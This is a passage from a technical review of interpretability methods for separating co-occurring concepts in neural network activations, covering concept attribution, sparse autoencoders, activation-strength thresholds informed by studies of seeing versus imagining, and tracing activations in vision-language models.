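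4. For each pair, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight. Credit each concept only with variation that the earlier ones did not explain.
5. Add up each concept's credits and report the rest as unexplained.

The fourth step assigns the shared variation. In the earlier example, context and concept shared 18% of the voxel's variation. If concept has the larger weight, the rule attributes 25% of the variation to concept and 2% to context.

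Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention that reduces false alarms. If a chair and a table had almost equal weights, a small change in the sample could reverse their order and move most of the credit from one to the other.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated images, where they knew that only 15 of 100 concepts affected the networks. They scored each method's error from 0 for an exact answer to 1 for a completely wrong one. In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, which is a single number, a regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

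The methods differed most in how they handled correlated concepts. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with relevant ones, probes gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance as irrelevant concepts with no such correlation. ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

The researchers also tested a skin-cancer network on images with a simulated microscope lens, which was absent from its training data. They raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON still assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, but the probe's figure rose to as much as 12%. In a similar test with timestamps, the difference of means assigned about 9% of the importance to a concept that should have had none.

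Perhaps the best evidence comes from a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. As a check that does not depend on ICON's rule for dividing attribution among concepts, the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Accuracy dropped to 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

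ICON could estimate how much of a layer's variation is associated with chairs after accounting for tables. It would not isolate a direction for chairs alone, because its combinations can mix several concepts. It can also attribute variation only to concepts that someone has labelled and that the network encodes linearly. The share of variation left unexplained gives some indication of how much it misses. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output was unexplained.

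### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without any labels. It is a small network, trained on another network's activations, that turns each pattern into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the pattern from them:

$$f = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers in $f$ to zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Ideally, one feature would stand for chairs and another for tables. But training rewards only rebuilding the pattern accurately from few active features, which can favour a feature that mixes the two.

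Suppose one feature is active for every chair, no feature is available for tables, and 80% of the chairs appear with a table, which adds 1 to the activation pattern in a separate direction. If the feature reconstructs only the chair, the average squared error from the missing tables is 0.8. If it also adds 0.8 of a table every time, the error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The mixed feature reconstructs the patterns much better, even though it adds part of a table to every chair that appears without one.

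*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that trained autoencoders can mix features that occur together. One toy experiment used two perpendicular features, one of which could be active only when the other was. An autoencoder with room for a single feature learned a mixture whose cosine with the rarer feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the more common one. When the features were merely correlated, a strong enough reward for sparsity could prevent the mixing, and an autoencoder with room for both learned them separately.

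Real autoencoders probably have too few features to avoid mixing concepts that occur together. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 128 and 65,536 features on the language model Gemma-2-2b. The mixing shrank as the number of features grew, but never reached zero. Wider autoencoders are also more prone to a different fault, called feature absorption. For example, a feature for "cities in the USA" may fail to respond to New York because a more specific feature responds instead. Similarly, a "furniture" feature could stay at zero for chairs.

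These researchers' measure for language models is indirect because nobody knows a language model's true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. None of the autoencoder designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. The design whose features best matched the true ones reconstructed the activations poorly, so a low reconstruction error is little reason to trust a "chair" feature.

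The harm from overlapping features depends on how often they are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure it as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. The chair and table patterns have a cosine of 0.71, occur together in 40% of the unmatched photographs and have an average product of 1.25, which gives 0.36. For a chair and a whale that never share a photograph, the figure would be 0 whatever their cosine.

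Costa and Tolooshams also show that some simple autoencoders tend to put features at right angles to each other if they are often active together. This would help separate chairs from tables, but it would misrepresent their patterns if those patterns actually overlap. Autoencoders with more flexible encoders preserve more of the overlap.

Evidence from image models is mixed. In CLIP, a widely used image model, *ConceptScope* (2025) describes autoencoder features that mark roughly where a concept appears in a picture. However, *BlueGlass* (2025) found that a feature for hands in an object detector was often active when the detector reported a knife or a phone, even when neither was in the image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) finds that ordinary autoencoders also treat neighbouring parts of an image as if their concepts were unrelated, so a feature may cover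 scattered pieces of an object instead of the whole.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reintroduces labels to train an autoencoder for an image generator. The autoencoder learns to give similar codes to examples of the same concept and different codes to examples of different concepts. Without this separation, suppressing one concept could damage others that share its features.

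Cornet and colleagues also work without labels. They subtract the activations of randomly paired inputs and cluster the differences. The resulting concepts matched known labels better than those from several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 13 of 20 tasks. But if most chairs appear with tables, most differences that involve a chair also involve a table, so the clusters may not separate the two.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, clustered the images that most strongly activated a single neuron. One neuron responded to underwater scenes. Depending on the threshold the researchers chose, its images either stayed in one group or split into general scenes and scuba divers. Even after the split, the average for the divers presumably still contained the water around them.

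On this evidence, sparse autoencoders do not reliably separate objects that often occur together. Their features are useful candidates for object concepts, but a researcher who finds one that seems to represent "chair" should at least check how it responds to a table with no chair present.

### When two concepts never occur apart

Suppose that in a collection of photographs, chairs and tables appear only together. The data then contain only the sum of their two patterns, (1.4, 1.4, 0.6). The chair could contribute (1, 0.4, 0.3) and the table (0.4, 1, 0.3), or the other way round, or the chair could contribute everything. These splits fit every photograph equally well, so no analysis of this collection can determine which is correct.

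Some methods return an answer even when the data cannot distinguish the two concepts. An orthogonality penalty can still produce two perpendicular directions, but the penalty, not the data, determines how they differ. ICON assigns all the shared credit to one of the two concepts. Subtracting the estimated table direction from the estimated chair direction leaves nothing, because the two estimates are the same, and this at least makes the problem obvious.

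The regression's estimates become imprecise well before the overlap is complete. If the labels for chair and table have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimate for the chair is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be with unrelated labels. In the unmatched collection, $r$ is 0.6 and the factor is about 1.6, which is manageable. If only 10 photographs in 1,000 show one object without the other, $r$ is 0.98 and the factor is about 25. Those 1,000 photographs then give an estimate about as precise as 40 photographs in which chairs and tables are unrelated.

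A few exceptions therefore improve precision more than a large number of ordinary examples. Adding 50 photographs of a chair without a table and 50 of a table without a chair makes the collection about as informative as 400 photographs in which chairs and tables appear independently. Reaching the same precision with more photographs of the original kind would take another 9,000.

Even these exceptions do not separate the chair from the table activity it evokes, because the two always occur together. In the example, one can see which part belongs to the table because the axes are named, but the units of a real network are not labeled.

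## Using activation strength to tell a present object from an evoked one

If a chair always evokes some table activity, no comparison of photographs can separate that activity from the chair's own. The evoked activity may still be recognisable because it is weak. In the three-axis example, a table in the photograph gives 1 on the table axis, while a lone chair gives 0.4. Someone who knows how high visible tables usually score could take 0.4 as a sign that no table is there.

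An object in the input may activate its concept more strongly than an association or a mental image does. If so, a researcher could set a threshold on the concept score and disregard anything below it. Most of the brain evidence comes from studies of imagination, because an experimenter can ask people to imagine a chair but has much less control over what a chair reminds them of.

### A threshold on the chair axis

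Suppose a researcher reports a chair whenever activity on the chair axis exceeds 0.5. This rule works for photographs of a chair or a table alone, but it fails on harder photographs.

| Photograph | Chair axis | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone chair | 1 | Chair | Yes |
| Lone table | 0.4 | No chair | Yes |
| Faint chair in a dark corner | 0.45 | No chair | No |
| Table with place settings, no chair | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | Chair | No |
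| Faint chair beside a table | 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85 | Chair | Yes |

The place settings cause a false alarm because they, like the table, usually go with chairs, so both raise the chair score. No other threshold fixes both errors. The faint chair scores 0.45 and the set table 0.6, so any threshold low enough to detect the faint chair also produces the false alarm.

In the last row the answer is right, but nearly half of the score comes from the table. The association helps here and often would in real photographs, but it means a score of 0.85 is not evidence that the chair is clearly visible.

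Removing the table direction first makes the threshold work better. With the filter from the previous section, (0.72, −0.31, 0.09), the faint chair scores 0.28 with or without a table beside it. The table with place settings scores 0.14, if the settings add nothing on the other two axes. A threshold of 0.2 classifies all five photographs correctly. Activation strength is therefore most useful as a second step, for handling activity evoked by things nobody labelled.

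### Seen and imagined chairs

*Distributed neural systems for the generation of visual images* (Ishai et al., 2000) used fMRI to compare seeing houses, faces and chairs with imagining them. Imagining an object produced visual cortex activity that depended on the object's category, but only in small subsets of the regions that responded to that category during seeing. Parietal and frontal areas also became active during imagery, though their activity did not depend on what people imagined.

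A smaller active region may simply result from a weaker response. An fMRI map shows only the voxels that pass a statistical test, so if imagining reduced every voxel's response by the same fraction, many voxels would no longer appear.

O'Craven and Kanwisher compared the size of the responses to seeing and imagining in two brain regions, one that responds strongly to faces and one that responds strongly to places. According to MIT News' *Brain imaging distinguishes between seeing and imagining* (2000), seeing produced a stronger response than imagining in every case. The imagined responses were still clear enough for the researchers to tell from single trials whether someone was thinking of a face or a place, with 85% accuracy in the best participants. Identifying the most active concept would therefore not show whether the person was seeing something or only imagining it.

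Findings from single neurons complicate the use of activation strength to tell a present object from an evoked one. Wadia and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of people with epilepsy, who first looked at objects and then imagined them. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) reports that about 40% of the neurons tuned to objects became active again during imagery. Wadia said that these neurons reactivated "with roughly equal strength" (quoted in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, Michigan Public, 2026).

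The two findings can both be true. Suppose 100 neurons each fire at a rate of 10 for a visible chair, for a total of 1,000. If 40 of them fire at the same rate for an imagined chair and the other 60 are silent, the total is 400. A voxel, or a concept score that adds up many units, would show a much weaker response, while a recording from one of the 40 neurons would show no difference. This favours measuring strength along a concept direction instead of in a single unit.

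Wadia and colleagues also trained a decoder that could tell seen objects from imagined ones using a small number of these neurons. Fleming and Dijkstra say it is unclear whether the decoder uses total activity or which neurons are active. In the second case, strength would be only part of the difference. They also think 40% is probably a lower bound, partly because noise hides some of the overlap.

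None of these experiments measured what seeing a chair evokes when the viewer is not trying to imagine a table. Such automatic associations may not be entirely separate from deliberate imagery. The review *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* notes that activity during imagery may partly reflect associations from memory, especially when the task does not require a detailed image. Automatic associations are probably weaker than deliberate imagery, which would make the threshold easier to set, but these results do not show that they are weaker.

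### Why seen and imagined signals add up

In the table of photographs, the activity from a visible chair and the activity evoked by a table added together. The brain seems to combine perception and imagery in a similar way, probably because both use the same neurons.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why a brain would use its visual system to imagine things. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it fits through a door needs to know how objects look as they move, and the visual system has already learned this. A separate system for imagination would need its own copy of that knowledge. Reusing the visual system takes fewer resources, but its activity alone then doesn't show whether a couch is present.

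#### One trial per person

It is hard to test whether people confuse real pictures with imagined ones, because once they realise that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) avoided this by giving each person a single critical trial.

Participants looked at flickering noise on a screen and imagined a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) tilted left or right. They did this ten times, each time rating how vivid the image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was just detectable. It was tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked participants whether a real grating had been on the screen.

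They compared three accounts of how people decide. Each account gives a different formula for the signal $P$ that a person compares with a threshold, where $X$ is the signal from the screen, $V$ is the signal from imagery and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor.

| Account | Signal | Prediction when the two gratings match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | $P = X$ | No more and no fewer "real" answers |
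| Imagery suppresses perception | $P = \alpha X - V$ | Fewer "real" answers |
| The signals mix | $P = V + \alpha X$ | More "real" answers, and more vivid imagery when people give them |

The second account comes from a 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky, who asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. All the participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images.

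The results from 272 people fitted the third account. When the gratings matched, 41% of people judged the grating real, compared with 25% when the gratings differed. Among people shown a matching grating, those who called it real had rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, versus 2.16 for those who called it imagined.

A simplified version of the model shows why it matters whether the imagined and real tilts match. The researchers set the threshold at 2.5. Suppose someone's imagery contributes 2 to the imagined tilt and the real grating contributes 1 to its own tilt. If the tilts match, the total is 3, which is above the threshold, so the grating seems real. If they differ, one tilt has 2 and the other has 1, so neither reaches the threshold.

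People might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating instead of their imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore repeated the experiment with no grating on the last trial. Forty of the 339 participants still reported one, and on average they rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (2.8 against 2.29).

With a summed signal, strong imagery can pass the threshold when nothing is on the screen, and a weak picture can fall below it and seem imagined. One result does not fit this simple model. Among people shown a matching grating, those who wrongly called it imagined had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone had the same fixed threshold, vivid imagery should have made them more likely to call the grating real. Perhaps people with vivid imagery set a higher threshold, since for them a strong image is weaker evidence that something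 is there.

#### More hits and more false alarms

Adding imagery to every trial should increase correct detections and false alarms together. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, tested this over many trials, in which people tried to detect a faint grating while either imagining it or not. The analysis uses the hit rate $H$, the share of gratings that people reported, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share of trials without a grating on which they reported one:

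$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of trial apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant they are to answer "yes".

In a made-up case, someone detects 84% of gratings and gives false alarms on 16% of trials without one, so $d'$ is 2 and $c$ is 0. If imagery adds half a standard deviation to the signal on every trial, the hit rate rises to 93% and the false alarm rate to 31%. The criterion falls to −0.5, but sensitivity is still 2, so the two kinds of trial are no harder to tell apart even though imagery has added more false alarms than hits.

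Among 96 people, imagining the grating lowered the criterion from 0.26 to −0.06. False alarms rose by 11 percentage points and hits by 6. Sensitivity also fell in this experiment, from 1.82 to 1.58, but did not change significantly in a second one. The effect was specific to the pattern people imagined, so imagining did not just make them readier to say "yes" to anything.

The criterion cannot show whether imagery strengthened the signal or lowered the threshold, because either change would produce the same answers. Dijkstra and colleagues consider a stronger signal more likely. Researchers studying an artificial network have an advantage because they can measure the activation before applying a threshold to it.

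#### Where the brain might keep the total

Dijkstra later led an fMRI experiment to look for the summed signal. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025) reports that people's judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Fluctuations in activity there predicted, trial by trial, when people would confuse imagery with perception.

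Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes an experiment in which people imagined diagonal stripes while looking for faint stripes on a noisy screen. The researchers think the anterior insula compares the signal from the fusiform gyrus with a threshold and produces a yes-or-no answer. The evidence is still correlational. Dijkstra told the magazine that the team hopes to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seem more real, though this is technically very difficult.

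The relevant strength is not necessarily the total activity in every visual area. When Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed older scans for the 2023 paper, the vividness of imagery had no significant effect on overall activity in early visual cortex, where the cortex first processes visual input, but it did affect how much information the activity pattern carried. A classifier trained on vivid imagery identified what people were seeing slightly more accurately than one trained on faint imagery (51.3% against 49.8%, with chance at 50%). A researcher should therefore measure strength along the concept direction and check that the chosen region or layer tracks whether the object is present.

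### SuperActivators in artificial networks

Researchers can test artificial networks for a difference in strength on a far larger scale. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, gave several networks images and texts in which people had marked where each concept appears. They calculated a concept score for every token, then compared two groups of tokens. For chairs, the first group would be tokens that lie on a chair, and the second, tokens from images with no chair.

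The scores in the second group formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. The first group's scores looked much the same in the early layers, but in later layers they developed a long upper tail because a small share of the tokens scored far above the typical background range. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens *SuperActivators*.

Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens on an object scored above the 98th percentile of the background group. The rest scored in the same range as most background tokens, so one token's low chair score is only weak evidence that no chair is there. However, most images that contained a concept had at least one token above the 98th percentile.

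#### How attention widens the gap

Goldberg and colleagues trace the tail to attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and VLMs. Consider a head that both looks for a concept direction and writes along it. If $s_i$ is token $i$'s concept score, the head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}.$$

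Each token adds a weighted average of all the scores to its own, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of this addition and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the attention that determines the weights. A high-scoring token gives most of its weight to other high scores, so it gains more than a low-scoring token.

Take an image with 20 tokens, one with a score of 2, one with 1 and 18 with 0, and let $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The calculation for one layer is:

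| Score before | Weighted average of all scores | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Both gaps were 1 before. Afterwards the upper gap is 1.42 and the lower one is 1.24, so the top token has pulled away from the rest. The paper proves that one such head multiplies the gap between any two tokens by

$$1 + \lambda\gamma \overline{V},$$

where $\overline{V}$ is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, averaged over the range between the two tokens. It is always positive when the scores differ, so every gap grows. Gaps at the top grow fastest when the weighted scores are skewed upward, with a few high values and many low ones.

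The growth eventually stops making tokens easier to tell apart. Once the scores are extreme enough, the high tokens all put nearly their full weight on the same top token, so they receive nearly the same addition. If tokens with scores of 10 and 9 both gain 100, their scores become 110 and 109, a ratio of almost 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers for this effect to dominate.

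The proof covers a single simplified head and extends to limited noise. As a check, the researchers looked for such heads in the networks and found some for every concept. Disabling these heads reduced the gaps more than disabling randomly chosen ones. The theory does not explain why a few tokens start with higher scores, and such a head would amplify a high score whether a chair or a set table had caused it.

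#### Detecting concepts from the strongest token

For detection, Goldberg and colleagues took the highest token score in each image and compared it with a threshold. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines missed objects and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

An F1 of 1 is perfect. The results below are for the VLM Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three collections of photographs. The last column shows the results when the researchers just asked the model whether the concept was in the picture.

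| Collection | Highest token | Average of all tokens | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Using the token with the highest activation also worked best on three text datasets. For most concepts, detection was most accurate when only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens on the object passed the threshold. A lower threshold included more of the object but also too much background.

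Probability explains part of this. If an image without a chair has 256 tokens, and each has a 2% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. To keep false alarms to 5% of such images, the chance per token would have to be about 1 in 5,000. Neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so the real chance of a false alarm is lower than this calculation suggests, but a rule based on the highest token still needs a strict threshold.

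The researchers trained each concept direction on labelled examples and tuned its layer and threshold, but they used the prompt without examples or tuning. The gap between 0.83 and 0.69 therefore does not quite mean that the model failed to use information in its own activations.

More importantly for chairs, the test compared images that contain a concept with images that do not, and did not single out images of the objects that usually appear with it. Photographs of tables with no chair would be a much harder test, especially since an absent concept can score fairly high, as "person" did on a picture of a dog. The results show that strength is a good cue for whether an object is present, but they do not show how well it would rule out an object that is only evoked.

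### Choosing a threshold on held-out photographs

If a researcher chooses a threshold and tests it on the same photographs, it will look better than it is. The researcher should therefore divide the labelled photographs into three sets: one for finding the chair direction, one for choosing the threshold, and one for testing the final rule.

Suppose the second set has 100 photographs with a chair and 100 without. Of those with a chair, 80 score 1 or more, and the other 20 show a faint chair and score 0.45. Of those without, 60 score 0, 30 show a lone table and score 0.4, and 10 show a table with place settings and score 0.6.

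| Threshold | Chairs found | False alarms | F1 | F1 if one photograph in ten has a chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 0.42 | 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The best threshold is 0.42 when half of the photographs have a chair, but 0.8 is better when chairs are rare, because many more photographs can then produce a false alarm. The second set should therefore contain chairs about as often as the photographs on which the rule will be used. People make a similar adjustment. In the 2021 experiments, participants' criterion was 0.60 when they knew a grating would appear on 20% of trials, and 0.25 when they knew it would appear on 80%.

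The second set must also include tables without chairs. If the 100 photographs without a chair were all streets and beaches scoring 0, a threshold of 0.3 would appear to work perfectly, but the rule would report a chair at every table without one.

Using a lower threshold in dining rooms because chairs are common there would count the same evidence twice, since the dining room has already raised the chair score by evoking a chair. This adjustment makes more sense after removing the room direction from the chair score.

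F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. Someone checking whether a VLM invented a chair may care more about false alarms and choose a threshold of 0.8 even if chairs are common. When there are too few labelled photographs to tune a threshold for every concept, a fixed rule can work nearly as well. Goldberg and colleagues set the threshold so that the top 10% of tokens on the object passed, and this beat the best alternative method on seven of eight collections.

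### Other things that change the strength

A low score can come from a chair that is present but hard to see. Contrast had a large effect in Dijkstra and Fleming's experiment. In a first version, with the grating at 4% visibility, only 12% of people said it was real. At 7% visibility, 44% did, although the grating was present both times. A chair in shadow could therefore easily score lower than a chair that is absent but evoked by a brightly lit dining room.

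An object's size affects its score most when a researcher averages over the whole image. If every token on a chair scores 1 and all others score 0, a chair covering 64 of 256 tokens has an average of 0.25, and one covering eight has an average of 0.03. The highest token score is 1 in both cases. But a small chair still gives the network less detail and fewer tokens that might reach the tail. The probes that Theodoridis and colleagues trained on road scenes also became less accurate as objects got farther away.

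Attention, in the psychological sense, also changes the response to a present object. Dijkstra and Fleming cite evidence that attending to a feature boosts its signal in proportion to the input, while imagery seems to add the same amount whatever the input. If so, attention would add little to the signal for an absent chair, but it could make an attended chair score much higher than an equally visible one the person ignored.

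An unusual chair may score low even when it fills a well-lit photograph. The concept direction usually comes from an average over many chairs, so it fits typical ones best. A beanbag could therefore score below a table with place settings, and then no threshold could accept the beanbag and reject the table.

A researcher can reduce some of these problems by comparing an object's score with the scores of known examples at a similar size and brightness. Photographs of one chair at several sizes and brightness levels show how far its score can fall while the chair is present. If small chairs usually score 0.45, a score of 0.4 for a small object in the corner does not rule out a chair, but the same score for a large object in the foreground probably does.

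### Strength and the parts of a chair

Activation strength can help separate what is present from what is absent, but it does not separate a chair's features from those of its surroundings. Like any method that filters out evoked activity, a threshold on strength keeps the activity for a visible table near the chair and discards the activity for a chair leg that is hidden from view.

A threshold on activation strength may fail to separate a chair's hidden parts from other objects the chair evokes. If a hidden leg reached 0.6 and an absent table only 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them, but only because more chairs have a fourth leg than have a table nearby. Nearly every chair stands on a floor, so a photograph of a chair cut out against white might evoke a floor more strongly than a hidden leg, even though the floor is not part of the chair.

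Brain scans give some reason to doubt that constitutive features are the best preserved when an object is absent. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* compared the patterns for seeing and imagining objects, and found that semantic associations matched more closely between the two than real-world size did. Size is arguably part of what makes something a chair, since a doll's-house chair is too small to sit on. The study measured the similarity of the patterns rather than their strength, but it suggests that the brain's representation of an absent object can include many of its associations.

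## Tracing an activation to the object, its surroundings or the text

A table with place settings can give a higher chair score than a chair in a dark corner, so it also helps to know where an activation came from. Image models divide a picture into small squares called patches. A chair score that comes from the patches showing the chair is better evidence of a chair than one from the table beside it or from the word "chair" in the user's question.

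### Splitting an image's score by attention head and patch

CLIP turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another, and the dot product of the two measures how well they match. Some classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, use this measure to score a photograph on concepts such as "beak" and "wings", then predict the species from those scores alone. The scores explain the prediction only if a high score for "beak" means that a beak is visible.

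Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether it does. They compared images of a class where a part was visible with images of the same class where it was not, and with images of another class that lacks the part. They repeated each comparison ten times with new random samples.

| Images | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Comparisons won by images without the part |
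|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The average score barely changed when the part was missing, but fell clearly when the class changed. A high score for "beak" may therefore indicate little more than the presence of a bird. The last column compares averages over groups of images, so it doesn't give the error rate for single photographs. Kazmierczak and colleagues also note that the images without the part included more close-ups, which may have raised the scores for that group.

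Their remedy, CHILI, divides the CLIP score into an object score and a context score. This is possible because the image vector is a sum. Each layer of the network adds its output to the running total, and each attention head's output is itself a sum over patches. The CLIP score $S$ then splits in the same way:

$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h} + \epsilon.$$

Here $A_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes from patch $i$, and $\epsilon$ covers everything that does not pass directly through an attention head. Each head therefore has a map of its contributions across the picture. CHILI uses the maps as follows:

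1. Replace each patch's value with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. This removes isolated spikes, which often occur where the network stores information about the whole image.
2. Mark the patches whose value is above the map's average.
3. Compare the marked area with a mask of the object's true outline. The overlap, IoU, is the area in both divided by the area in either.
4. Average $1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}$ over many images to get the head's weight $w$, where $\alpha$ is a constant.
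5. Multiply the smoothed map by $w$ for the object score and by $1-w$ for the context score, then add up all the patches.

Suppose head A usually follows the outlines of chairs and has a weight of 0.9, while head B mostly follows their surroundings and has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and the smoothing, two photographs might give these scores for "chair":

| Photograph | Head A | Head B | CLIP score | Object score | Context score |
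|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and table | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Table only | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The lone table gets 40% of the first photograph's CLIP score, but only 21% of its object score.

Despite its name, the object score includes every patch of the photograph, not just those showing the object. Each head has a single weight that applies to all patches, so head A's response to a table still counts at 90%. Counting only the chair's patches would require a mask of the chair in every new photograph, which would mean already knowing that the photograph contains a chair.

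The object score was only modestly better than the ordinary CLIP score at separating images with the part from images of the same class without it. The AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 for monuments, and from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds. Even on ImageNet, an image with the part outranks one without it only about 60% of the time, which is too unreliable for judging a single photograph. Using object scores in a concept bottleneck model lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 72.8%, so the context had been slightly useful for classification.

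Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures only what a head adds directly to the final vector, not what the head passes on to later heads. The method also assumes that each head deals mainly with objects or mainly with context. The median filter could remove small objects along with the spikes, such as a chair that covers four patches or fewer.

### Where an activation appears and what causes it

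Even a perfect map would not show where an activation came from, because attention copies information between patches. Suppose a chair patch has a value of 1 on the chair axis and a table patch has 0. If an attention head adds 30% of the chair patch's activation to the table patch, the table patch will have a value of 0.3 on the chair axis. Information about the surroundings can move into the chair patch in the same way. This may be why removing the background changed the activations of an object's own patches in the experiments by Vilas and colleagues.

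Some features are active everywhere except on the object. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. They looked for the features that contributed most to recognising each kind of object. For many classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the most important features was active across the background and inactive on the animal.

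Such a feature depends on the animal, even though it looks like a background detector on a heatmap. When the researchers masked the animal, the feature disappeared, whereas a true background detector would have stayed active. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

A feature of this kind for chairs would be active on the wall and the table, but only when a chair was in the picture. Someone who accepted activations only from the chair's own patches would discard this feature, even though it would be good evidence of a chair.

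Other activations have no position in the picture. DINOv2 has a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that occur only in registers, and the ones they examined reflect properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects.

Researchers need to test what causes an activation as well as map where it appears. One test is to remove the object's information and see what changes. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this by replacing the tokens at an object's position with an average token. Models became much worse at identifying the object, though they sometimes still named it from context.

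*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on three models. Removing the object's tokens reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random tokens. Without the object's tokens, the models located the object less than 10% of the time but still classified it correctly 20% to 30% of the time.

Those remaining successes could mean that the models inferred the object from the scene, or that the vision encoder had already copied information about the object to other patches. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could also hide the object in the photograph before the encoder processes it. A model that still names the object must be inferring it from the scene. If the model names the object only when the tokens are removed after encoding, the information had probably spread to other patches.

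### Why attention to the image is weak evidence

The amount of attention a VLM gives to the image when it writes a word such as "chair" may not show whether the word comes from the picture. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured this attention in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. On average, the model gave the image more attention when writing words for objects in the photograph than when writing words for absent objects. At the same position in the description, however, it usually gave the image as much or more attention when writing words for absent objects.

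Both can be true because attention to the image falls as the description gets longer, and false objects tend to come later. A made-up example shows how the averages reverse:

| | Attention early in the description | Attention late in the description | Share of mentions that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| False objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

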